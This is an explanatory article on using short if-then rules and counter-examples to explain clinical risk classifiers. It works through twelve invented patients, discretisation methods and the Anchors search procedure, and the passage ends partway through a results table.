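# Explaining a Classifier to Clinicians with Short Rules and Counter-Examples

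## What a short rule can tell a clinician about a classifier

In medicine, a classifier is a computer model that assigns a patient's record to one of a fixed set of classes. These classes are diagnoses or levels of risk, such as high or low risk of returning to hospital within 30 days. An algorithm fits a modern classifier to past records with known outcomes, and the result may be a vote among hundreds of decision trees or a neural network with millions of weights. Such models can be accurate, but a person cannot follow one from input to output by reading it. A short if-then rule, such as "if creatinine is at least 1.5, then high risk", describes part of what the classifier does in terms that clinicians already use. Such a rule will usually have exceptions, so a fair explanation also shows cases that break it.

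A physician about to discharge a 72-year-old patient with diabetes after a planned admission might see "high risk of readmission" on the screen. The physician could keep the patient another day, book a clinic visit for the same week, or change nothing. The label alone does not help with this choice because it comes without the reasons a colleague could give for the same prediction. The classifier may have reacted to kidney function, which the team is already treating, or to a typing error in the record. According to Hatwell, Gaber and Azad (2020) in *Ada-WHIPS*, uptake of such systems has been slow because practitioners have to reason about an output and verify it before they make a final decision. They hesitate to accept a model that gives them no way to do so, even if it is demonstrably more accurate.

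Hatwell and colleagues also give a rule from real readmission data. Their classifier rated one patient as low risk, and their method returned four conditions that a clinician can check against the notes in a few seconds: at most one inpatient visit, no emergency visits, no outpatient visits and at most five diagnoses. These conditions held for 16.5% of cases, and 98.1% of those were low risk, compared with 65.0% of all cases. The display also showed that when a patient fails one condition, the 98.1% drops by between 39.6 and 58.1 percentage points, depending on the condition, which puts it below the rate for all cases.

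### Twelve invented patients

Real datasets are too large to check by hand, so the following example uses twelve fictitious patients and a fictitious classifier that sorted them by risk of readmission within 30 days. The kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood, so a high value suggests they are working poorly.

| Patient | Age | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Admission | Diabetes | Classifier output | Readmitted |
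|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 78 | 1.9 | emergency | yes | high | yes |
| P2 | 74 | 1.7 | emergency | no | high | yes |
| P3 | 81 | 1.6 | emergency | yes | high | yes |
| P4 | 69 | 2.1 | emergency | no | high | yes |
| P5 | 72 | 1.8 | elective | yes | high | yes |
| P6 | 66 | 1.6 | elective | yes | high | no |
| P7 | 83 | 1.1 | emergency | no | low | no |
| P8 | 77 | 1.7 | elective | no | low | no |
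| P9 | 58 | 1.0 | emergency | yes | low | no |
| P10 | 64 | 0.9 | elective | no | low | no |
| P11 | 70 | 1.2 | elective | yes | low | yes |
| P12 | 61 | 1.3 | emergency | no | low | no |

The classifier's hidden logic is to predict "high" when creatinine is at least 1.5 and the patient either is an emergency admission or has diabetes. It does not use age, although a clinician looking at the table might guess that it does. Nobody could write a real classifier's logic in one sentence, so an explanation has to approximate it from the outside.

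A condition is a test on one variable, such as "creatinine at least 1.5" or "admission is emergency". Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, write every condition as an interval. "At least 1.5" becomes the interval from 1.5 to infinity, and "is emergency" becomes an interval that holds a single value. A rule joins one or more conditions with "and" and ends with the class that the classifier is said to give. A patient either meets the conditions or does not, so checking a rule takes no arithmetic.

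The other common format, a list of variables with weights, lacks that last property. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, object that a reader of such a list cannot tell whether the weights computed for one case also hold for the next. They propose a practical test of understanding, which measures how often people are right when they are confident about what a model will do with an unseen case. A rule helps with this because it states which cases it covers. If the next patient's creatinine is 1.1, the clinician knows that the rule about 1.5 does not apply.

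Take the rule "creatinine at least 1.5, so high". Four shares describe it.

| Measure | Definition | Value for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of all cases that satisfy the rule's conditions | 7/12, or 58% (P1 to P6 and P8) |
| Precision | Share of covered cases to which the classifier gives the rule's class | 6/7, or 86% (all but P8) |
| Outcome precision | Share of covered cases in which the patient's real outcome is the rule's class | 5/7, or 71% (all but P6 and P8) |
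| Fidelity | Share of cases in which a rule set and the classifier give the same class | 11/12, or 92%, with "otherwise low" added |

Precision is hard to interpret without a baseline. The classifier gives "high" to six of the twelve patients, so a rule that predicts "high" for every patient would have a precision of 50%. Adding the creatinine test raises that to 86%. Measuring fidelity requires a predicted class for every patient, but the rule alone gives none to the five patients below 1.5. Adding the default "otherwise low" makes the rule set complete, and it then disagrees with the classifier only on P8.

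Raising a rule's precision usually lowers its coverage. Adding "and admission is emergency" to the rule raises precision to 4/4 but cuts coverage to 4/12. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, found the same trade-off on four public healthcare datasets, where rules from the Anchors method kept high precision but covered fewer patients as the required precision went up. However, a rule that covers few cases may capture an exception worth knowing about, as *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* points out.

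Some papers use these terms in other senses. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025), which deals with rules for clinical risk, defines the "fidelity" of a single rule as the share of covered samples on which the rule and the model agree, which is precision as defined in the table. The paper also warns that doctors and patients might not fully understand a rule even though its logic is explicit, a problem that no measure in the table would reveal.

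Authors also measure precision over different populations. Ribeiro and colleagues use artificial records. For tabular data, they hold the rule's conditions fixed and draw the rest of the row from a validation dataset. With the twelve patients, this means giving everyone a creatinine of, say, 1.7 and leaving the other columns alone. The classifier then returns "high" for ten of the twelve, all except P8 and P10, so precision is 83% instead of 86%. The gap is small here but could be larger on other data. Hatwell and colleagues object that artificial samples put too much weight on unlikely or impossible patients. However, the samples also include combinations that a small dataset lacks. For clinicians, one advantage of measuring precision over observed cases is that every case is a real patient with a chart.

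The difference between precision and outcome precision matters most for the decision to act. Precision, at 86%, measures the rule against the classifier's predictions. Outcome precision measures it against actual returns to hospital, and is lower, at 71%, because the classifier wrongly put P6 at high risk. P8, whom the classifier put at low risk and who did not return, counts against both figures. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging, draws a similar distinction between fidelity, the match between explanation and model, and plausibility, the match between explanation and medical knowledge or ground truth. Its example is a classifier that tells sick from healthy patients by patient information in the background of the image. An explanation that highlights this background is faithful because it shows what the flawed classifier relies on.

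A faithful rule can also be dangerous to follow. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk model that had learned to assign patients with asthma a lower risk of complications, because it did not account for the aggressive care they typically receive. The rule "asthma, so lower risk" would describe that model well, and a physician who read it as a description would find a serious defect in the model. But if the physician took the rule as medical advice, they would withdraw the care that kept the patients safe.

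### Describing a classifier and being one

A local explanation concerns a single prediction, so it suits a physician at the discharge desk who has a question about one patient. For P5, the 72-year-old, a suitable rule is "creatinine at least 1.5 and diabetes, so high", which covers P1, P3, P5 and P6 and holds for all four. It does not explain why P2, who does not have diabetes, is also at high risk. A global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour over all patients, so it suits a hospital deciding whether to buy the system. In the example, the global explanation consists of two rules, the one above and "creatinine at least 1.5 and emergency admission, so high". With "otherwise low" as the default, they agree with the classifier on all twelve patients.

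Real classifiers cannot be reduced to two rules, which is the main argument for explaining one prediction at a time. Guidotti and colleagues reason that the boundary between the classes may be very complicated across all patients but still simple near any one of them. But each local rule holds only for patients similar to the one it explains, and a clinician who collects such rules over a month of discharges has no guarantee that together they describe the whole classifier.

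Global explanations often take their rules from a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the classifier. An early example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik describe in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It queries a trained neural network and grows a decision tree from the outputs. On a heart-disease dataset of 303 patients, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly and the extracted tree 81.8%, while a tree that a standard algorithm grew directly from the patient data reached only 71.0%. The extracted tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases, so for about six patients in a hundred it would have given a clinician reasons for a class that the network had not assigned.

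Hatwell and colleagues consider such explanations useless in a safety-critical setting. Their own method starts from the class that the classifier gave the patient, so the explanation always refers to the right class, which they describe as perfect fidelity by design. A rule with perfect fidelity in this sense can still fail for other patients. For example, "Creatinine at least 1.5, so high" has the right class for P5 but fails for P8.

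All of these rules describe another model, but a rule can also be the model, or part of it, and the two kinds look identical on paper. *Personalized and Reliable Decision Sets* (2021) presents a clinical decision support system made of rules, some of them drawn from the medical literature or from practitioners' experience. Each rule applies on its own and in no fixed order, and the design limits the number and length of the rules to make them easier to interpret. Because these rules are the model, their fidelity is complete by definition, and the system can be tested only against patients' outcomes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for models of this kind instead of explained black boxes. A clinician who sees a rule on a screen therefore needs to know whether the computer used that rule or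 whether someone fitted it afterwards.

In the earliest medical systems, the computer did use the rule it showed. MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the early 1970s to identify the bacteria behind severe infections, ran on several hundred rules acquired from experts. One rule concluded, with a certainty of 0.8, that an organism was *Neisseria* if its gram stain was negative and its shape was coccus. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) collected the project's papers in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*. Its chapter *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recalls that explanation began as a debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, before the group saw that physicians could use it in English. By the time Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a physician could type WHY to see the rule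 behind a question and HOW to see which rules had established a fact. These explanations were exact but shallow. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* observed that such rules condense models of disease, and that only this deeper knowledge can justify them. Acquiring the knowledge from experts proved to be the bottleneck, as González-Alday, García-Cuesta and colleagues (2023) recount in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, and interest moved to models learned from data. Rules were then used to describe these models. Hayashi (1990), in *A Neural Expert System with Automated Extraction of Fuzzy If-Then Rules*, extracted them from a neural network for medical diagnosis, and in the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik introduced a method that treated the network as a black box. By 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues and Guidotti and colleagues were producing a separate rule for each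 prediction.

### Three meanings of "counter-example"

People use "counter-example" for several different things, and a clinician should draw a different conclusion from each. Strictly, a counter-example is a case that meets a rule's conditions but that the classifier puts in another class. The only counter-example to "creatinine at least 1.5, so high" is P8, who has a creatinine of 1.7 and an output of "low". P8 counts against the rule but not against the classifier, which correctly predicted that the patient would not return within 30 days. P8 also shows the two facts that the rule leaves out: the patient came in for a planned admission and does not have diabetes.

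A counterfactual is a hypothetical record made by changing a patient's record so that the classifier gives it a different class. For example, P5 has a creatinine of 1.8, and lowering it to 1.4 changes the output from "high" to "low". The altered record no longer meets the rule's condition, "creatinine at least 1.5", so it shows where the rule stops applying but doesn't contradict it. If creatinine stays at 1.8 and diabetes is changed to "no", the output also becomes "low". This record still meets the condition, so it contradicts the rule in the same way as P8.

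The overlap explains some of the confusion in the literature. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) uses rules that set bands a signal must stay within, and it calls a rule "broken" when an altered signal leaves the band and belongs to the opposite class. Strictly, the rule still holds, because it made no claim about signals outside its band. Some search methods use the overlap. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) tested rule-finding algorithms on synthetic classifiers whose correct rules were known. On the most complex classifier, which had eight components, a genetic search returned rules with counter-examples in 11% of cases, while the version that used counterfactuals never did.

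Readers can also go wrong by treating a counterfactual as a plan. Padmanabhan and colleagues stress that explanations of a predictive model describe associations the model has learned, not causes. Changing P5's creatinine to 1.4 in the record changes the label, but a drug that lowered it to 1.4 would not necessarily keep the patient out of hospital. No treatment changes "diabetes: yes" to "no" by the day of discharge.

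People also apply the word to patients like P6. The rule and the classifier both give "high", but P6 stayed out of hospital. The rule correctly describes the classifier's output for P6, and the classifier's prediction is wrong. The classifier made the opposite error for P11, a patient with a creatinine of 1.2 whom it rated "low" but who was readmitted within 30 days. The rule does not cover P11, so a screen that lists only the exceptions among covered patients would not show the one readmission that the classifier missed.

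If a display puts P6 and P8 under one heading, the physician cannot tell whether to doubt the rule or the classifier. P8 has no bearing on the 72-year-old at the discharge desk, who has diabetes. P6 is relevant because P6 was also an elective patient with diabetes and raised creatinine whom the classifier labeled high risk, yet P6 did well. One such patient is not enough to overrule the label, but it is a reason to check P6's chart for what was different.

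## Turning measurements and categories into rule conditions

The rule "creatinine at least 1.5, so high" depends on a number that a person or an algorithm had to choose. Most methods that search for rules first cut a numerical variable into a few intervals, a step called discretisation. The choice of cuts matters because a rule can use that variable to separate two patients only if a cut falls between their values.

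### Where to cut a measurement

The simplest methods ignore the classifier's output. Equal-width binning divides the range from the lowest to the highest value into intervals of the same width. Among the twelve patients, creatinine runs from 0.9 to 2.1, so two intervals meet at 1.5, which matches the classifier's threshold only by chance. With three intervals, the cuts fall at 1.3 and 1.7, and if each interval includes its lower limit, P12 (1.3, low risk) shares the middle interval with P3 and P6 (1.6, high risk). With two intervals, adding one extreme value, such as a dialysis patient's creatinine of 9.0, would move the cut to 4.95 and leave all twelve patients below it.

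Equal-frequency binning, also called quantile binning, puts the same number of patients in each interval, so an outlier has little effect. *Discretisation of conditions in decision rules induced for continuous data* stresses that identical values must go into the same bin, even if this makes the bins unequal. The sixth and seventh creatinine values in the example are both 1.6, so no cut can split the patients six and six. Cutting "above the median" puts five patients above the median and seven at or below it, which groups P3 and P6 with the low-risk patients. The median also depends on who is in the dataset, so it would be higher on a kidney ward even though the classifier is the same.

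Information gain uses the classifier's output and is based on entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a share p of the group is "high", the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 0 bits when all patients have the same class and 1 bit when half are "high". *Improving the prediction accuracy in classification using the combined data sets* describes the usual procedure, which goes back to Catlett and to Fayyad and Irani. The algorithm tries every boundary between neighbouring values, averages the entropy of the two sides, weighted by size, and keeps the boundary with the lowest average. It can then repeat this on each side.

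The example starts with six "high" and six "low" patients, so the entropy is 1 bit. A cut between 1.3 and 1.6 leaves five patients below it, all "low", with an entropy of 0. Above it are six "high" patients and P8, with an entropy of 0.592. The weighted average is 5/12 × 0 + 7/12 × 0.592 = 0.345, so the gain is 0.655 bits. The midpoint between 1.3 and 1.6 is 1.45. Rounding it to 1.5 keeps every patient on the same side of the cut, and a clinician will find 1.5 easier to remember. Both cuts split the twelve records the same way, but the classifier still labels P5's record "low" when its creatinine is changed to 1.45, so 1.5 is the better choice.

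The analyst has to calculate the gain from the classifier's output, not the patients' outcomes. With actual readmissions, the best cuts would be 1.15 and 1.75, tied at a gain of 0.311. Either cut might help predict readmission, but this classifier's output doesn't change at either one.

Clinical cut-offs come from guidelines or from reference intervals, which usually span the middle 95% of healthy people. Doctors know these cut-offs and may have a course of action for them. But a limit that separates healthy from unusual values may not be the point where the classifier's prediction changes. The table assumes an upper limit of normal of 1.2.

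| Method | Condition | High- and low-risk patients who meet it | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal-width bins | creatinine at least 1.5 | 6 and 1 | 0.655 |
| Median | creatinine above 1.6 | 4 and 1 | 0.196 |
| Information gain | creatinine at least 1.45 | 6 and 1 | 0.655 |
| Clinical limit | creatinine above 1.2 | 6 and 2 | 0.459 |

With the clinical limit, P12 becomes a second counter-example and precision falls from 86% to 75%.

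On real data, a model can use familiar limits and lose little performance. In *Lung Cancer Detection Using Bayesian Networks*, Henriksen, Van Daalen and colleagues (2025) compared reference intervals with data-driven cuts on 20 blood tests from 9,940 Danish patients with suspected lung cancer. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with cancer above a random patient without it. When an algorithm learned the model's structure from data, the AUC was 0.756 with either kind of cut. When clinicians drew the structure, it was 0.735 with reference intervals and 0.748 with data-driven cuts, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The cuts were far apart, however. The data-driven cut for creatinine was 68.5, which is normal for both men (60 to 105) and women (45 to 90), so a rule built on it would puzzle most physicians.

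Models with similar AUCs can label the same patient differently. At a probability threshold of 50%, the clinicians' model with reference intervals detected 44.4% of cancers and correctly cleared 83.3% of the other patients. With data-driven cuts, it detected 37.1% and cleared 87.5%. These were predictive models, so the study does not measure how well either kind of cut would describe an existing classifier.

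Information gain has a weakness of its own, which is that it judges one variable at a time. In the example, "age at least 65" has a gain of 0.311, although the classifier ignores age. Type of admission, which the classifier does use, has a gain of only 0.021, because it matters only when creatinine is high. Fayyad and Irani's stopping rule guards against cuts like the one for age. It accepts a cut only if the gain exceeds

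[log₂(N − 1) + log₂(3ᵏ − 2) − kE + k₁E₁ + k₂E₂] / N,

where N is the number of patients, E, E₁ and E₂ are the entropies of the whole group and of the two sides, and k, k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of classes present in each. For creatinine the threshold is 0.454, so the cut passes. For age it is 0.509, so the cut fails and age remains a single interval.

A variable with a single interval cannot appear in any rule. *Importance of Characteristic Features and Their Form for Data Exploration* reports that two entropy-based methods each removed six variables from one dataset in this way. In the Danish data, the algorithm found no cut for potassium, amylase or lymphocytes. Removing a variable is useful if it is irrelevant, but this step could also remove a measurement that matters only in combination with another, before the search for rules begins.

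### What coarse cuts cost in accuracy

The roughest option is to cut each variable once, at the median. Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization* to see how well very short formulas could perform. They turned every variable into yes/no features, selected at most ten, and computed the formula with the fewest errors on the training data. From formulas within one percentage point of the best, they took the one with the fewest features. They ran XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, on the original values.

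| Dataset | Rows | Features in the formula (average) | Accuracy of the formula | Accuracy of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 683 | 3.8 | 95.9% | 97.1% |
| Heart disease | 303 | 3.9 | 81.2% | 80.8% |
| Hepatitis | 155 | 2.7 | 80.7% | 79.0% |
| RoadSafety | 111,762 | 5.4 | 73.1% | 83.2% |
| EyeMovement | 7,608 | 5.5 | 55.3% | 67.2% |
| Electricity | 38,474 | 7.5 | 72.1% | 93.3% |
| Covertype | 423,680 | 2.5 | 74.7% | 97.8% |

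The coarse formulas lost almost no accuracy on the three medical datasets but lost 10 to 23 percentage points on the four large benchmarks. The cuts may not be the only cause, since the formulas also used far fewer variables than XGBoost. The medical results are encouraging but come from small datasets. Five of the ten splits of the hepatitis data produced the same formula, and its accuracy ranged from 61.5% to 92.3% depending on the test patients, so a difference of a point or two means little.

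*Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (2023) isolates the effect of the cuts more cleanly by giving data already divided into intervals to two rule learners that normally choose their own cuts. RIPPER became less accurate on most datasets, and the other learner did on five of seven. One way to limit the loss is to adjust the finished rules to recover information that the cuts discarded, as *QCBA* (2017) does. Another is to choose the cuts during the search, as Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2024) did in *Globally Interpretable Classifiers via Boolean Formulas with Dynamic Propositions*. On several of their seven datasets, this produced shorter or more accurate formulas than median cuts, although in the worst case the experiments took days on powerful computers.

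Free cuts can also produce strange limits. For one diabetes dataset, the search returned "age between 25 and 60 and glucose between 128 and 196". This formula classifies a patient with a glucose of 250 as not having diabetes. The upper limit presumably fits a few cases in the data, but doctors would not accept it. A one-sided condition ("glucose at least 128") would be easier to defend, even if it were somewhat less accurate.

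Dividing measurements into ranges (discretisation) can change an explanation even when accuracy stays the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined SHAP and LIME, two methods that give each variable a weight for one prediction. Discretisation shifted SHAP's weights by up to 59 times its own random noise, yet the three most important variables remained the same. The paper did not test rules, but a rule states its threshold, so its reader is probably more exposed to such shifts than someone who only wants to know which variables matter.

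### Conditions on categories

The simplest condition on a categorical variable is an equality, such as "admission is emergency", which needs no cut-off. If a variable has many categories, each equality covers few patients, so it helps to group categories, as in "discharged to a nursing home or a rehabilitation clinic". The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of categories. Five categories allow 30 groups, not counting the empty group and the group of all five. Most of these make no medical sense, so it is safer for clinicians to define the groups in advance. Grouping also loses detail. Henriksen and colleagues put current and former smokers together, so no rule on their data could separate someone who stopped 30 years ago from someone who smokes today.

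Some categories have an order, such as cancer stages I to IV. The natural condition for these is a cutoff such as "stage III or higher", and four stages can be split in only three places. Software may return "stage I or IV" if it treats the stages as unordered, or "stage at least 2.5" if it treats them as ordinary numbers.

Many classifiers accept only numbers, so analysts use one-hot coding, which replaces a categorical variable with one yes/no column per category. In Jaakkola and colleagues' short-formula study, this increased the number of variables from 13 to 25 in the heart-disease data and from 32 to 324 in RoadSafety. If a rule is read directly from the columns, a clinician may see a condition such as "admission_emergency > 0.5". A rule search may also combine "emergency: yes" with "elective: yes", which no patient can satisfy. Methods that test the classifier on artificial records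 can create such a patient by changing one column, and the classifier will still return a class for that record.

Negated conditions can be subtly misleading. The heart-disease data record a thallium scan of the heart as normal, fixed defect or reversible defect. "No fixed defect" therefore covers both normal scans and reversible defects, which can be a sign of poor blood supply, so the condition sounds more reassuring than it is. Translating the columns back into the original variable and naming the remaining categories avoids this. The resulting rule may be longer, and at least one measure of rule length counts numerical and categorical conditions differently.

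### Missing tests, units and related variables

Values are often missing from a patient's record because doctors order a test when they suspect something, so "creatinine not measured" is evidence of how the patient looked to the team. Many studies lose this information. Jaakkola and colleagues deleted all rows with missing values in their short-formula study. Henriksen and colleagues included only patients with at least 17 of the 20 blood tests. They then deleted up to 30% of values at random and found little change in the AUC, but tests don't go missing at random in a hospital.

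Replacing a missing measurement with an average can be worse than deleting the row. Suppose nobody had measured P9's creatinine. The average of the other eleven patients is 1.54, and because P9 is an emergency patient with diabetes, filling in that value would change the classifier's output from "low" to "high". The screen could then show "creatinine at least 1.5 and diabetes" as the reason, even though P9 never had the test. It is better to make "not measured" a separate condition and to mark every filled-in value on the display. However, a "not measured" condition reflects the habits of one hospital and may not hold in another.

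Rule thresholds and patient values must also use the same units. Danish hospitals report creatinine in µmol/L, and 1.5 mg/dL is about 133 µmol/L. If a hospital entered its values in µmol/L without converting, every patient would satisfy "at least 1.5". Unit mistakes are easy to make. Henriksen and colleagues' tables give creatinine in mmol/L, which would make every value a thousand times too high.

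Two variables that rise and fall together can replace each other in a rule. Neutrophils are a type of leucocyte, or white blood cell, and in the Danish data the median leucocyte count was 1.18 higher in patients with cancer and the median neutrophil count was 1.11 higher. A search's choice between the two counts may depend on a few patients, so a slightly different sample could reverse it. A clinician who sees only the neutrophil rule might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores leucocytes. Naming the close substitutes next to the rule would prevent this mistake.

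Clinicians can check only some derived variables (variables calculated from other variables). Body mass index needs only height and weight. The estimated filtration rate of the kidneys is calculated from creatinine, age and sex, and doctors know it because laboratories report it. If a score exists only inside the classifier's software, nobody at the bedside can confirm that the patient meets a condition based on it.

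### Sharp limits and fuzzy conditions

A common objection to all such cuts is that they treat a creatinine of 1.49 and one of 1.51 as different, although the gap is smaller than ordinary variation between two blood samples. One reply is to use fuzzy conditions, in which "creatinine is raised" can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. If the degree is 0 up to 1.3, rises in a straight line to 1 at 1.7, and stays at 1 above that, then 1.49 is "raised" to a degree of 0.475 and 1.51 to 0.525.

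In *Fuzzy-LORE*, Maaroof, Moreno and colleagues (2022) applied this to a classifier that a hospital in Reus, Spain, uses to assess the risk of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. One input is HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. A value of 9 counts as "8 to 9" to a degree of 0.2 and as "more than 9" to a degree of 0.8. The method multiplies the lowest degree among a rule's conditions by the rule's degree of support, then chooses the class with the highest result.

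On the test patients, the fuzzy explanations always agreed with the classifier's output, but so did the explanations from an earlier version that used ordinary decision trees. The fuzzy version was better mainly at producing counterfactuals. Maaroof and colleagues did not measure whether doctors found the fuzzy rules easier to use.

Fuzzy rules suit the Reus classifier because it uses fuzzy terms, but they can mislead when a classifier has a sharp threshold. The invented classifier treats 1.6 and 2.1 alike, yet "raised" would apply to P3 only to a degree of 0.75. If the classifier's output does change abruptly at 1.5, a clinician whose patient is at 1.49 should know that. With fuzzy rules, and the fuzzy exceptions that some methods attach to them, a clinician also can't simply check whether a patient meets a condition. Printing the patient's value next to the limit ("creatinine 1.51, limit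 1.5") keeps the rule sharp and shows how close the patient is to the limit.

### Rewording numerical conditions for doctors and patients

A European project on arm lymphoedema, a swelling that can follow radiotherapy for breast cancer, took the conditions off the main display. Its model has 301 rules with numerical conditions. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* describes how the team first grouped related columns into factors a doctor would recognise. Three smoking columns became "smoking", and four kinds of radiotherapy became "radiotherapy technique". For each patient, the software then scores how often each factor occurs in the rules that apply.

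For one patient with a predicted risk of 27%, the list began with "lymph nodes involved: 7", with a weight of 100%, followed by the radiotherapy technique (95%). Further down were a body mass index of 32.5 (85%) and "never smoker" (77%). Thirty people, both AI experts and non-experts, rated the raw rules, a list of this kind and a radar chart for four patient profiles. The list and the radar chart both scored significantly higher than the raw rules for interpretability and usefulness, and ratings did not differ significantly between experts and non-experts.

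People preferred the list in the ratings, but it contains less information. It does not give the number of lymph nodes at which a rule starts to apply, or whether never having smoked raises or lowers the risk. The weight reflects how common a factor is in the rules, not how much the risk would change without it. Because the list contains no "if this, then that" statements, no patient can be a counter-example to it.

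The team kept the rules in some form. According to an abstract from the radiotherapy congress ESTRO (2026), the application shows the factors as a table and a radar chart but still offers the model's raw output. The design drew on interviews with 13 oncologists and focus groups with 34 former patients. A trial began in France in September 2025, with a target of 724 patients, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official summary. The trial compares patients whose predicted risk is shared with them and their doctors with patients whose risk is not, so it will not show whether the factors or the original conditions explain the prediction better.

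## Finding a rule for one patient's prediction

P1 is a 78-year-old emergency patient with diabetes and a creatinine of 1.9, and the classifier's output is "high". A rule for P1 can use four conditions: creatinine at least 1.5, emergency admission, diabetes, and age at least 65. Each can be in or out, so there are 16 possible rules, few enough to test by hand. With 30 conditions there would be about a billion, so the main methods search selectively. They run patient records through the classifier and use only the class it returns. Anchors uses these classes to test candidate rules one after another, while LORE and LUX use them to fit a small decision tree around the patient and read a rule from it.

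### Anchors: adding conditions until the class holds

An anchor is a rule that the patient satisfies and that nearly fixes the classifier's output, whatever values the other variables take. Let f be the classifier, x the patient's record and A the rule. Let D be a distribution of altered records, and D(z | A) the same distribution when every record z satisfies the rule. The precision of A is then the probability that f(z) = f(x) for a record drawn from D(z | A). Ribeiro and colleagues require

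P(precision of A ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

with τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05. Among the rules that pass, they prefer the one with the highest coverage, which is the probability that a record drawn from D satisfies the rule.

τ limits how many exceptions the rule may have, and δ limits the risk of accepting a rule with more exceptions than that because of a lucky sample. A survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), gives a shorter formula in which 1 − δ is the precision itself, so it doesn't separate the two limits. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the method by reusing and transforming earlier rules, keeps both settings.

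The simplest search is greedy. It starts with no conditions and at each step adds the one that raises precision most. The table shows this search for P1 under three ways of choosing the patients. Anchors uses the second, which takes whole rows of real data and overwrites the rule's variables.

| Rule for "high" | Real patients who satisfy it | Whole rows, conditions overwritten | Each variable drawn independently |
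|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 6/12 (50%) | 6/12 (50%) | 133/288 (46%) |
| Age at least 65 | 6/9 (67%) | 6/12 (50%) | 133/288 (46%) |
| Emergency | 4/7 (57%) | 7/12 (58%) | 7/12 (58%) |
| Diabetes | 4/6 (67%) | 7/12 (58%) | 7/12 (58%) |
| Creatinine at least 1.5 | 6/7 (86%) | 10/12 (83%) | 19/24 (79%) |
| Creatinine at least 1.5 and emergency | 4/4 (100%) | 12/12 (100%) | 100% |
| Creatinine at least 1.5 and diabetes | 4/4 (100%) | 12/12 (100%) | 100% |

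Creatinine scores highest in the first round in every column. Its three figures differ because the only records that break the rule are elective patients without diabetes, and each method produces a different share of them. They make up one of the seven real patients with raised creatinine (P8) and two of the twelve rows (P8 and P10). When the features are drawn independently, "elective" (5/12) and "no diabetes" (6/12) occur together in 5/24 of cases, slightly more often than in the rows, so the rule holds in 19/24.

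None of these figures reaches 95%, so the search adds a second condition. Adding "emergency" brings all three to 100%, and the search can stop. With a threshold of 80%, the search would have stopped at creatinine alone under the first two methods, but independent draws would still have required a second condition. The way the software draws its patients can therefore determine the length of the rule.

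Accounts of how Anchors generates neighbours disagree. Guidotti and colleagues write that it uses the same method as LIME, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the two distributions closely related. But for tables, the original paper specifies that the rest of the row stays together, as in the 10/12 case. A precision figure from any such tool is hard to interpret unless the display also shows where the patients came from.

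### How many altered patients to test

A real dataset has too many possible rows to count, so Anchors estimates a rule's precision from a sample of altered patients, each of which requires one call to the classifier. Anchors treats the choice of the next condition as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate rule is a machine, each altered patient is a pull, and the payout is 1 if the classifier still returns the original class.

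An algorithm called KL-LUCB chooses which candidate rules to sample. For each candidate it keeps an estimate of precision with a lower and an upper bound. At each step it draws one patient for the rule with the highest estimate and one for whichever other rule has the highest upper bound, then updates both. It stops when the second rule's upper bound exceeds the first rule's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.1. Most of the calls therefore go to rules whose precision is hard to tell apart. In P1's first round, "age at least 65" would soon drop out. In the second, "emergency" and "diabetes" are equally good, so no number of draws could separate them, and the search can move on only because of the tolerance.

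The winning rule must still meet the 95% requirement, so Anchors keeps drawing patients until the lower bound is above 0.95 or the upper bound is below it. If a rule's true precision were 95%, the chance of 59 draws in a row returning "high" would be just under 5%, so a single test at the 5% level needs at least 59 patients without an exception. KL-LUCB needs more because it compares many rules and checks them repeatedly. Rejecting a rule can take fewer draws. For example, the classifier might predict "low" for 5 of the first 30 patients drawn for "creatinine at least 1.5". A rule with a true precision of 95% would do that badly less than 2% of the time.

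A greedy search cannot undo a bad early choice, and it looks for the shortest rule, although a longer one may cover more patients. The full method uses a beam search, which keeps the ten best candidates in each round and extends each one. It stores the valid rule with the highest coverage so far and drops any candidate that covers less, since adding conditions cannot raise coverage. For P1, both two-condition rules survive and each covers 4 of 12 patients, so either could appear on the screen.

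In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME's lists of weights by testing both on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students saw one explanation, then a second, and after each they predicted the classifier's output for ten new cases, though they could answer "I don't know". The study used one dataset about income and one about re-arrest after prison.

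| Dataset and explanations seen | Correct with LIME | Correct with Anchors | Answered with LIME | Answered with Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Income, two | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% |
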